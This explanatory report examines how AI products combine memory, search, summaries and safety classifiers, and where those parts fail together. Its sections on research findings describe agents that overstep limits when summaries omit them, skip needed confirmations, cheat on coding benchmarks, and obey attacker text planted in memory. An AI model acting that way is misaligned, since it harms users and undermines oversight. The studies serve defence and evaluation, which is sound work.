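The computation needed to update a user's profile depends heavily on how much text the process reads each time. If a user has had 500 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, reading all of them to write a new profile takes a million tokens. Reading the old profile, at 2,000 tokens, and two new conversations takes only 6,000.

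The cheaper method permanently loses details, as repeated compaction does, and can also carry a false inference from one version of the profile to the next. OpenAI has not said which method it uses, or whether the fivefold saving comes from reading less, using a smaller model or something else.

### Claude's move in the other direction

At first, Claude kept no profile of the user and searched past chats only when the user asked, as Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* reported. Anthropic then added a running summary of the user's conversations. It extended this feature to all users in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it*. A background process updated the summary every 24 hours.

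Anthropic has since replaced its background summary for nearly everyone. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves notes on separate topics during the chat. OpenAI made the opposite change, from notes written during the conversation to a profile written in the background.

With Claude's newer design, if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can use the new date, whereas the old summary could lag by a day. But Anthropic describes no process that revises a topic simply because time has passed. The core model may still work out that a trip is over if the topic includes its date, but it may not if the topic gives the timing only as "next week".

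The change also ended a useful feature of the old system. Deleting a conversation used to remove its contents from the summary within 24 hours, according to an earlier edition of Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Now the memories remain, and the user has to delete them separately.

### Searching old chats instead of keeping a profile

Claude subscribers can search their past chats. The software finds passages related to a query and adds them to the context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search appears in the conversation as a tool call, with links to the chats it found.

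A search of past conversations can return what the user wrote, so the product does not have to select in advance which details to save. It also avoids storing a false inference, though the core model can still misread what the search returns. But as with retrieval after compaction, something has to prompt the search. A request like "Give me five ideas for dinner" does not prompt one, so a vegetarian may get a list of meat dishes unless the model has already been given a profile that includes their diet.

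A profile, however, takes up space even in conversations where it isn't useful, and it can't hold everything. The two methods therefore work well together, with a short profile for facts that matter often and a search for the rest.

Current products combine methods of remembering users to different degrees. ChatGPT searches the user's history for relevant context only when this is likely to improve an answer, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Depending on the user's plan and region, it can also draw on uploaded files and connected services such as Gmail.

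Google's assistant, Gemini, has been able to draw on relevant past chats since February 2025 (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (Google, 2026) describes two kinds of memory: instructions that users save, which stay until they delete them, and "personalised insights" that Gemini generates from their chats.

### What can users see and change?

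By November 2026, all three products had a page where at least some users could read what the product had stored about them.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the page contains | A high-level summary | Every stored topic | A summary sorted by category |
| Can the user correct it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive subjects | May appear if the user shares them | Not stored unless the user opts in | Gemini may use them |
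| After the user deletes a chat | Separate saved memories can remain | Memories remain | Gemini stops using information from that chat |

Google's page is the newest. It is officially for adults in the United States with a paid Google AI plan, but Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that it also worked in a browser on a free account outside the country. The page includes a history of changes, according to India TV News' *Google Gemini gets new Memory Summary tool*. This could help users see when a false statement entered their profile.

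OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's summary is incomplete and may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources ChatGPT does not display individually. Below some answers, ChatGPT lists chats, files or emails that contributed, but this list may also be incomplete. ChatGPT may therefore have false information about a user even if the user finds no mistake on the summary page.

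Anthropic makes the stronger promise that users can see exactly what Claude remembers. This promise applies to stored topics, but if a subscriber has search turned on, the core model can also retrieve old chats that never produced a topic. Even a chat started with memory turned off remains searchable from other conversations. To keep a chat out of both memory and search, the user has to open it in incognito mode.

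The same gap affects sensitive subjects. By default, Claude does not store information about subjects such as health, religion or politics in memory, and it never stores immigration status or criminal history there, even on request. But a subscriber's chats about these subjects stay in the history, where a search could presumably find them.

### Correcting a memory and removing it

Users can correct a mistake fairly easily when they can see it. In all three products, they can edit the stored text, and in ChatGPT and Claude they can also point out the mistake in a chat.

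Removing a fact completely is harder, because the product may have copies of it in several places. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes future references less likely but leaves the original source in place. Suppose a user wants ChatGPT to forget a job offer that she turned down. She may have to delete:

- the entry in the memory summary
- any saved memory about the offer
- every chat in which she discussed it
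- the contract she uploaded

If the offer letter is in her email, she may also have to disconnect Gmail. If she misses one of these, ChatGPT could use the offer again.

Willison concluded in 2025 that archiving a chat would keep it from influencing later ones. OpenAI now lists archived chats among the places where users must remove information, so archiving probably no longer prevents this.

Turning memory off does not remove everything either. ChatGPT can create new memories from the remaining chats if the user turns the feature back on, and OpenAI may still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Claude users can either pause memory, which keeps the stored topics, or reset it, which deletes them permanently.

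A provider may also keep data that the product no longer uses to personalise answers. OpenAI can keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it, but disconnects it from the user's account.

For many people, keeping a subject out of memory from the start is easier than removing it later. All three products offer temporary or incognito chats that add nothing to memory. A less drastic option is to keep the subject in a project. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced project-only memory, which lets a user keep woodworking chats, for example, apart from everything else. Claude's projects have their own memory too, but chats outside a project can use it unless the user changes a setting.

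Because a profile is ordinary text, users can also take it to another product. Google's *Make the switch* describes how Gemini gives the user a prompt to paste into their current assistant. That assistant writes a summary of the user's preferences, which the user then pastes into Gemini. Anthropic has a similar feature that it calls experimental. The new product receives only what the old assistant wrote, so it can inherit a false inference without the conversations that would show it to be wrong.

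## What can go wrong where the components meet?

A product can fail even when every component works as intended, because each component processes text that another one wrote, selected or shortened. Testing the classifier, the summariser and the memory feature separately can miss these failures.

### One question, many components

Suppose a paediatric nurse asks a chatbot for help with a ward rota, and its memory feature stores the sentence "User is a paediatric nurse". Months later, at home with her own child, she asks the chatbot how much paracetamol is too much for a toddler who weighs 12 kilos.

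The core model has the profile in its context window, so it gives a precise clinical answer with limits per kilo. That answer would suit a nurse at work, but a parent whose child may have just emptied the bottle needs to be told to get emergency advice straight away. The answer is unsuitable for her even though it is accurate and the stored fact is true.

Her question also has to pass input screening. Anthropic lets Claude Opus 5.5 answer everyday health questions but sends dual-use toxicology requests to the older Opus 5. A question about how much medicine is too much could be classified as either, and the profile might affect which. If the conversation grows long, compaction could shorten her question to "asked about toxic doses in children", which looks more suspicious than what she wrote. The memory feature could store a similar sentence and load it into later chats about something else.

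The example is invented, and the evidence for its parts varies:

| Components | What could happen to the nurse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Profile and core model | She gets an answer meant for someone at work | Researchers have measured memories changing answers to other questions |
| Profile and classifier | The profile changes whether the system flags her question | Measured with retrieved documents, plausible for profiles |
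| Summary and classifier | The summary leaves out why she asked | Plausible |
| Memory and classifier | A stored note causes flags in later chats | Anthropic confirms that stored text can cause blocks |
| New core model and old probe | The probe misjudges her question | Follows from how probes work |

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) examines a more serious version of the problem in the first row. It finds that harmless personal memories can lead the core model to treat a risky request as appropriate, and that the effect depends heavily on what is in the profile. For the nurse, "works on a children's ward" might have a different effect from "has been under a lot of stress".

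### Blocks caused by stored text

Anthropic's classifiers also check stored and retrieved text, so text the user didn't type can trigger a block. Anthropic's help page gives no figure for how often this happens.

A sentence in a stored profile can do more damage than the same sentence in a message, because it is included in every conversation that loads the profile. Suppose 1 user in 2,000 has a note that triggers the classifier every time, and there are no other false alarms. If everyone sends the same number of requests, the overall false positive rate is only 0.05%, even though the affected users never get an answer from the model they chose.

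Soon after Fable 5 launched, users reported refusals of harmless prompts, as Claburn (2026) describes in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Claburn blames over-vigilant classifiers, but stored text from memory or files could also cause the model to refuse a greeting. Sending the same greeting from an account with no memory or files would help to separate the two explanations.

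Bricken and colleagues warn developers that a flagged message left in the history can cause another block when the user tries again. Retry buttons and the steps that follow a tool call often build their own requests. If one of these requests leaves out the setting that falls back to a second model, the user gets a refusal even though that model could have answered.

If a filter blocks the output partway through a tool call, the application receives an incomplete instruction that it can't read, and the developer has to remove it before another model continues.

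### Harmless documents can change a verdict

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, measured how much the surrounding text affects a guard model. They gave five open models 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five related passages from Wikipedia. They then calculated a flip rate:

flip rate = number of verdicts that changed / number of cases

The passages changed an average of 10.9% of the verdicts on requests, ranging from 3% for the least affected model to 24% for Llama Guard 4. On average, 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Every request in this test was harmful, so a wrong verdict meant a missed harmful request, and the share missed rose by about 7 percentage points.

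When the guard models checked answers, the passages changed 8.4% of their verdicts. The team examined 150 of these changes by hand and judged 64% to be mistakes. Llama Guard 4's verdicts changed more often than any other model's on requests but less often than those of the other Llama Guard models on answers, so a developer would need to test a guard model separately for each job.

One passage was enough to cause most of the flipped verdicts. Passages chosen at random also flipped verdicts, so the effect doesn't depend on the documents being relevant. More reasoning and an instruction telling the model about the extra context each helped only slightly.

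The classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI run may be steadier than these open models. But a memory feature similarly places extra text beside a request, so a classifier that performs well on requests alone could perform worse once the product adds a profile.

The added text can also make a prompt too long for the classifier. When the team attached eight passages, most requests no longer fitted into Llama Guard 2's context window. Pal and colleagues report that 2.1% of production prompts at Uber exceed the screening classifier's length limit, and that the system rejects them without running the classifier. A developer who adds memory or search to a product therefore has to decide how to handle prompts that are short enough for the core model but too long for the classifier.

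### What a summary does to the next component

An agent's safety can depend on which model wrote its summary. In *Governance Decay*, a study of rules lost in compaction, Chen tested different combinations of agent and summariser. Each agent broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs when GLM, an open model, wrote the summaries, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek or Claude wrote them.

GLM had seemed reliable as an agent, but it broke the rules in 53% of runs when it worked from a summary written by DeepSeek. Its good record had come from its own summaries, so a developer who switched to a cheaper summariser could make an agent less safe without changing the agent itself.

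*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tests whether agents overstep their limits because a conversation has been shortened or because the summary leaves those limits out. Agents worked from the full conversation, a summary that kept the limits on what they could do, or a summary that omitted them. They overstepped their limits in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them, and never in the other two conditions. The experiment used four subject areas in which failures were especially common, so 87% is not a typical rate. The result is still strong evidence that omitting the limits caused the failures, since shortening the conversation caused none when the summary kept them.

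These experiments measured what agents did, not how a safety classifier judged the summary. A classifier could plausibly err in either direction. It may flag the nurse's next question if the summary omits her reason for asking, or pass a question about a relative's daily routine if the summary omits an earlier threat against that relative. Results from She et al. suggest that the effect could be substantial. A provider could measure it by running the same classifier on full conversations and on their summaries, then counting how often its verdict changes.

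### Patterns spread over many messages

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can't add up weak evidence. Suppose a certain kind of question is twice as likely to come from someone who plans harm as from anyone else. One such question means very little. If ten of them count as independent evidence, together they are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to come from someone who plans harm. If 1 user in 10,000 has such plans, the odds become

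1,024 / 9,999 ≈ 0.10

or a probability of about 9%. The pattern justifies a closer look, but closing the account automatically would be wrong in about ten cases out of eleven.

Uber's guard checks each turn separately, and Pal and colleagues list checking whole conversations as future work. The guard also checks only the user's request and the final answer. If the assistant takes a wrong action through a tool in between and then writes a polite, ordinary reply, neither check covers the action.

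Automated searches across conversations, such as OpenAI's, can look for these patterns, but a provider can't search conversations it has agreed not to keep. A privacy agreement that removes one risk can therefore also remove this safeguard.

### Memories that apply too broadly

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent carries a reasonable preference into a situation where it shouldn't apply. No attacker was involved. In one experiment, a user told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent wrote a note, and the software loaded it into a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, such as changing where a large payment would go.

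| Source of the memory | Later behaviour | Without memory | With the agent's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to skip confirmation on small chores | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts without a needed check | Under 1% | 66% to 81% |
| The same request | Claude Opus 4.7 acts without a needed check | Under 1% | 35% to 58% |
| Request for kindness after bad news | Sonnet 4.6 prefers the user's weaker poem | 21% | 55% |
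| Complaint about uncritical feedback | Opus 4.7 finds flaws in sound arguments | About 1% | 60% |
| Legitimate repair of outdated software tests | Opus 4.8 cheats on a coding benchmark | 29% | 74% |

Fable 5's rate of cheating barely changed, so the problem doesn't affect every model equally. However, Fable 5 became far more likely to find flaws in sound arguments.

Much of the damage comes from the way the agent writes the note. Liang and colleagues write the user's conditional permission as (act, *c*₀), meaning "act without asking in situation *c*₀". If the note keeps only "act", an agent that follows it exactly will act without asking in every situation. If acting without asking is safe only in *c*₀, the agent's rate of harmful actions rises from zero to the share of later tasks that fall outside *c*₀. A model compared 599 notes with what the users had said and rated 93% of the notes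 as broader.

Better notes would solve only part of the problem. When Liang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the original conversation instead of a note, the models still acted without a needed check in 10% to 60% of cases. The breadth of a note also didn't consistently predict how dangerous it would be, so checking only the notes can't reliably identify the harmful ones. A safety classifier would have even less evidence to use, because a note such as "prefers not to confirm routine deletions" breaks no rule.

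The experiments probably show a larger effect than most users would experience, because the team chose later tasks outside the memory's scope and a note in a real product would compete with many others. *PersistBench* (2026) tests 18 models for related problems, namely whether memories leak into unrelated conversations and whether a user's stored beliefs make a model agree too readily.

### Hostile text that stays in memory

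An agent may read an email or web page that contains an attacker's instructions. Their effect normally ends with the session, but a product with memory may store them as if they were the user's own preferences and apply them for months.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed one such text in a document or message and then gave the agent ordinary tasks over many sessions. They tested five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. The planted text changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. A text refined for each system did so in 30% to 71% of runs.

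Storing the text is only the beginning. The memory system must also retrieve it later, and the agent must act on it. The share of later tasks that the text affects is therefore

share affected = share that retrieve it × share of those in which the agent acts on it

Two of the systems, A-MEM and Graphiti, stored the unrefined text in at least about 98% of runs. A-MEM retrieved it in 89.8% of later tasks and Graphiti in 33.4%. Once either system had retrieved the text, the agent acted on it about 23% of the time, so it affected 21.0% of tasks with A-MEM and 7.8% with Graphiti. The difference came almost entirely from retrieval, which a test of what enters memory would not have measured.

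Planted text can also multiply, because an agent that acts on it may record what it did and so create a new memory with the same instruction. Across the five systems, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved the planted text retrieved at least one of these later copies, with or without the original. Deleting the original entry may therefore not remove the instruction from memory.

The effect was weaker when memory already held about 50 sessions of ordinary history. The text then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks across the five systems, and none with Letta. But because each run contained many tasks, it still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs with Memora.

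MemoryDojo did not test defences, but *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen of them using 1,227 cases and ten core models. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent did what the planted text was meant to make it do.

| Defence | One harmful record | Harm spread over several records | Harm that appears only in a certain situation | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
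| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Less weight for unreliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Consistency check before storing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Combined defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

The consistency check works best when a single record is harmful on its own. It works less well when records look plausible individually and cause harm only when the agent reads them together. Weighing sources at retrieval helps with this second kind of case but does little for the first, which is why using both methods works best.

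When no text was planted, the combined defences lowered accuracy only from 94.4% to 93.8%. But attacks still worked in about one case in nine, which is a serious risk for an agent that handles payments. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports a similar gap in protection. Attacks succeeded about half the time on two agents, and existing defences against prompt injection covered the problem only partly.

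All these figures come from research setups, and the memory features in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may be more or less resistant. Gao and colleagues found that text from tools and other agents did more damage than text from users. This suggests a product should record each memory's source, so it can treat a sentence from a web page differently from something the user said.

### When a new model makes an old probe useless

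The weights in an activation probe make sense only for the core model whose activations the provider used to train it. Suppose a tiny model has two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and uses the first to represent harmful content. Training might produce this probe:

*z* = 3 · *a*₁ + 0 · *a*₂

Harmful text gives *a*₁ = 1 and *a*₂ = 0, so the score is 3, or a probability of about 95%. If a new model represents the same content in the second activation instead, the same text gives *a*₁ = 0 and *a*₂ = 1, and the score falls to 0, or 50%. The new model still has the information, but the old probe's weights don't match where it is now represented.

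If the new model has a different number of activations, the probe won't run, and engineers will notice immediately. A model with the same number is more dangerous because the probe still produces scores that look normal. The probe loses more accuracy the more the activations have changed, so a small update may do little harm.

Replacing the probe also affects the rest of the cascade. If a system adds the scores of a probe and a text classifier, its weights and thresholds were chosen for that pair, and a new probe may produce scores on a different scale. The text classifier can stay, but its training examples may not cover the new core model's writing style.

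The provider may also need different rules. Biology questions do not trigger a fallback in Opus 5, but Anthropic gave the more capable Opus 5.5 biology classifiers similar to those of Fable 5. The nurse could ask the same question before and after an upgrade and get a fallback only the second time, even if nothing went wrong.

### When new traffic makes an old threshold wrong

A threshold depends on the traffic that the provider used to set it. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless chemistry questions and 0.05% of everything else. If chemistry makes up 1% of traffic, the overall false positive rate is

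0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.05% ≈ 0.07%

If several universities then sign up and chemistry rises to 10% of traffic, the product will interrupt about 0.25% of harmless conversations, about three and a half times the previous rate, even though the classifier and threshold are the same. Adding a memory feature could have a similar effect without any new users, because the classifier's input would then include profiles that were absent when the provider set the threshold.

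Uber found that classifiers trained for particular assistants became less accurate when an assistant's job changed or engineers used them on a new assistant. So it gives a general model the rules as text, which engineers can edit without retraining. They test each new version of the rules on clear examples, attacks and samples of live traffic. The final test excludes the examples that prompted the change. After a person approves the version, it runs in shadow mode and then on a small share of traffic. If it performs badly, Uber keeps or restores the old version.

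Pal and colleagues report that the deployed guard wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. They also note that when the old and new rules disagree, people have to label a sample to determine which is right. The error rates apply to the assistants as they were at the time, and engineers have to update the rules when an assistant gains a new tool or document source.

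## Does dividing the work make the system more capable?

An added component can make a product more capable if it gives the core model something it lacks, such as a recent document, a way to test its answer or a record of its earlier reasoning. Dividing one problem among several copies of the same model helps much less often, and much of the apparent gain disappears when a single model gets the same computation.

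### The case for several components

*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that solves 30% of programming contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise this to 35%. Software that generates many solutions with the same model and tests each one might reach 80%.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the attempts are independent and the tests always recognise a correct program, the chance of solving a problem in *k* attempts is

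1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it every time. The method also needs a reliable test, which is available for a program but not for most letters or medical advice. Where a test exists, the software can also send the result back to the model and ask for a revision. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this kind of refinement loop the defining theme of that year's work on its reasoning benchmarks.

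Developers can change a prompt, a filter or a search tool much faster than they can train a new model. A search component can also supply facts from after the model's training and limit an answer to files the user has permission to open.

Cheaper parts can do the simple work. Zaharia and colleagues cite FrugalGPT, which learns to send each request to a suitable model and matched the best single service at up to 90% lower cost. That figure is a best case, but as with a cascade of classifiers, the system saves money because most requests don't need the most expensive model.

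When components run one after another, their delays add up. If a product has to answer in 100 milliseconds, time spent searching leaves less time for the model. Better scheduling can recover some of the lost time. *Towards Resource-Efficient Compound AI Systems* (Choudhry, Choukse and colleagues) reports that a prototype finished workflows up to about 3.4 times faster in a preliminary evaluation.

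Narrow components can also limit a strong core model. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 729 tasks in business software. With a catalogue of tools that each performed one operation, the model completed 32.9% of the tasks. With one general tool that could send any request to the software, it completed 73.5% at less than a third of the cost. The catalogue had no tool for many of the tasks, but even on the 444 it covered, an agent with a command line completed 72.7%, compared with 51.6% using the catalogue.

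### What a handover loses

Suppose one agent reads a long contract and passes a one-page summary to a second agent, which answers a question about it. If the summary omits a deadline, the second agent can't use it. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this with a standard result called the data processing inequality:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

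Here *Y* is the correct answer, *C* is the full context, *M* is the message made from it, and *I* measures how much one variable reveals about another. The message can't reveal more about the answer than the context does. An ideal single agent with the full context can therefore do at least as well as the pair, because it could write the same message and then follow the second agent's steps.

Real models use their context imperfectly, as context rot shows. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the context they gave to a Qwen model. A chain of agents did better than a single model when they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, but the single model stayed ahead when they only added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. Dividing work among agents seems to help when misleading text would derail a single line of reasoning, but a long context alone may not be enough reason to do it.

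### Functions that move into the core model

Developers often train a later model to do what a separate component did before. CSET cites DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which combined choosing moves and evaluating positions in a single network. Users of early language models had to ask for step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to reason that way. Anthropic says earlier Claude models needed a complex helper program to play Pokémon, whereas Fable 5 finished the game using only screenshots.

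A component that makes up for a weakness in the model is likely to be temporary. One that supplies outside information should last longer, because training can't give a model information such as the emails a user received this morning. Memory may even become more valuable as models improve. In Anthropic's tests on the card game Slay the Spire, access to saved files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

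### One model or several, with equal compute

Several agents usually use far more computation than one, so simple comparisons between them are misleading. When five copies of a model debate over three rounds, the software calls the model 15 times, and the later calls also include the other copies' answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, found that one such debate used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers. A fairer comparison is with a single model that answers repeatedly, using its most common answer as the result.

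One of the nine earlier studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited shows how much this matters. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Debate among five agents | 71.5% |
| Vote among the five agents' first answers | 74.7% |

Debate appears to improve on a single answer, but not on a vote among the answers the agents gave before debating. The vote also takes less computation because it skips the debate. Across the audit, several agents beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also had a repeated-answer baseline. In 53 of those, the agents did not beat that baseline. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these numbers don't measure how common the problem is in the field.

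Tran and Kiela fixed the number of thinking tokens instead. Their questions required the model to combine several facts. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One model | Chain of agents | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, the models produced almost no useful reasoning. Above that, the single model usually did better, although debate did nearly as well by 10,000 tokens. The single model may compare slightly better than the table suggests, because Gemini models often stopped well short of the token allowance when they answered in one call and produced more visible reasoning when the work was divided.

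The type of task matters more than these averages suggest. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. It reports changes relative to a single agent's score, so a gain of 80.8% would raise a score of 40% to about 72%.

| Task | Arrangement | Change from one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | One agent coordinates the others | +80.8% |
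| Web browsing | Agents exchange messages directly | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All the multi-agent designs | −39% to −70% |

Financial analysis divides easily into separate questions, whereas each step of a plan depends on the one before. Adding agents also tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%. Unchecked agents passed on more of each other's mistakes than agents whose work went through a coordinator. These are tendencies, since Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. It was better at predicting which design would perform best, and was right in 87% of held-out cases.

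*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that one model working through all the steps in a single conversation performed about as well as separate agents built on the same model. It leaves open whether mixing different models would do better. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) tested seven workflows with GPT-4.1 and reports gains on some tasks and losses on others, but the workflows used different numbers of tokens.

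According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication can help when agents have different information, when an outside check rejects wrong answers, or when different models make different mistakes. Anthropic's probe and text classifier work well together because they make different mistakes.

Agents that have different information also need to share it well. In one experiment, five copies of a small Llama model each received part of the evidence for a multiple-choice question. Debate found the right answer 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used about the same number of tokens. But guessing would have scored 25%, and replacing the agents' messages with messages about other questions raised the score to 24.8%. A single copy that received all the evidence scored 92.5%, so with this model at least, it was a mistake to split up evidence that one copy could have read whole.

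### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores came from the same core model, but with different harnesses (the software that connects the model to the games).

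The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, Provider Adapter, also preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and used OpenAI's compaction when the conversation grew long. By default, ARC Prize does not give models extra tools such as code execution.

The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, so they are not an exact comparison. Matching the levels still leaves a large gap:

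| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

ARC Prize runs each test once, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little. Extra computation can't explain the gap between the harnesses, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every level. They also used 49% fewer tokens on games that Astra solved with both harnesses.

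An earlier OpenAI experiment helps explain the result. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

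OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so part of the gap may come from testing a model in conditions it wasn't trained for.

The Astra result is strong evidence that managing context well can make a product much more capable, but weak evidence that dividing work among models does. Astra played the games in both tests, and the Provider Adapter mainly let it build on its own earlier work. OpenAI's developer guide suggests that the same model also writes the compacted summaries.

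Comparisons between models also need to use the same harness. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

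The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a familiar environment with a harness hand-made for that game, and 0% in an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill in the first result came from the people who built the harness. OpenAI's context management is more general than that harness, since ChatGPT and Codex use it for ordinary work.

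Other companies also claim large gains from a harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Opus 5 achieved this score with the SDK, compared with 30.16% on the official test. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and ARC Prize does not normally verify results of this kind.

### What does a score "with fallback" measure?

Artificial Analysis labels its result for Claude Opus 5.5 "with fallback" because Anthropic's classifiers can pass some requests to an older model, so two models may have contributed to the score. Artificial Analysis used the same label for Fable 5, and there is enough published detail about Fable 5 to explain what the label means.

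If the second model takes over a share *q* of the tasks, the score is

*S* = (1 − *q*) · *A* + *q* · *B*

where *A* is the core model's average score on the tasks it completes and *B* is the second model's average on the rest. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 with fallback a score of 60 and Opus 4.8 a score of 56. About 8% of the tasks fell back. If Opus 4.8 did as well on those as on the others, it contributed about 4.5 of the 60 points. Counting the same tasks as failures would have left Fable 5 at about 55.5, slightly below Opus 4.8.

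This calculation is rough, because the index combines several tests and a fallback can happen partway through a task. But it shows that how blocked requests are treated can determine which model ranks first. A score with fallback is the better guide for a customer whose work resembles the test, since it measures the product they would buy. It is a poor guide to what the core model can do without its safeguards, and it is of little use to a virologist, because most of their requests might go to the second model.

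### Can a restriction make a product more capable?

Memory and search can improve the core model's answer. A safety classifier mainly controls whether the user receives that answer, so adding one to a given core model doesn't make the product better at the user's task. It could still give users access to a more capable model if the provider would otherwise have withheld that model.

Anthropic makes this argument for Fable 5, which it launched with a very broad biology classifier instead of delaying everyone's access by weeks or months.

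Biologists lost little from the early launch compared with waiting. They would have used Opus 4.8 during the delay, and their blocked requests went to the same model at launch. Most other people gained a stronger model. Anthropic said at the time that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback.

The length of the delay is also plausible, because Anthropic introduced the narrower classifier about two months after the launch. That classifier still blocked professional biology research, so the delay would have been longer if Anthropic had waited for one precise enough for biologists.

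The benefit to other users may have been modest, however. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by four points on the general index, but Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5 as unavailable in mid-June, about a week after its release. Opus 5 followed about six weeks after Fable 5's launch. It scored 61 against Fable 5's 60, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and did not send biology questions to another model. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that it also cost less, at an average of $2.03 per index task compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. A general index may miss some of Fable 5's advantage on very long tasks, but its lead on typical work seems to have lasted only weeks.

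The argument also assumes that Anthropic would have held Fable 5 back, and there is some evidence for this. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its first model of this class to selected organisations and said that a general release depended on stronger safeguards.

It is harder to judge whether the early launch was worth the risk. During each extra week of access, someone could get a harmful request past the classifier. A broad classifier should miss fewer of these requests than a narrow one, which supports Anthropic's choice to start broad. Outsiders can estimate what users gained from the early release, but they can't estimate how much danger it added without a published detection rate.

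## Who controls the system, and who can see what it did?

The provider of a hosted product chooses the core model and the auxiliary models around it, and can change any of them without asking users. Because the components are separate, the provider can make some changes quickly. For example, when Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block, it rewrote a policy and retrained a classifier without retraining the core model.

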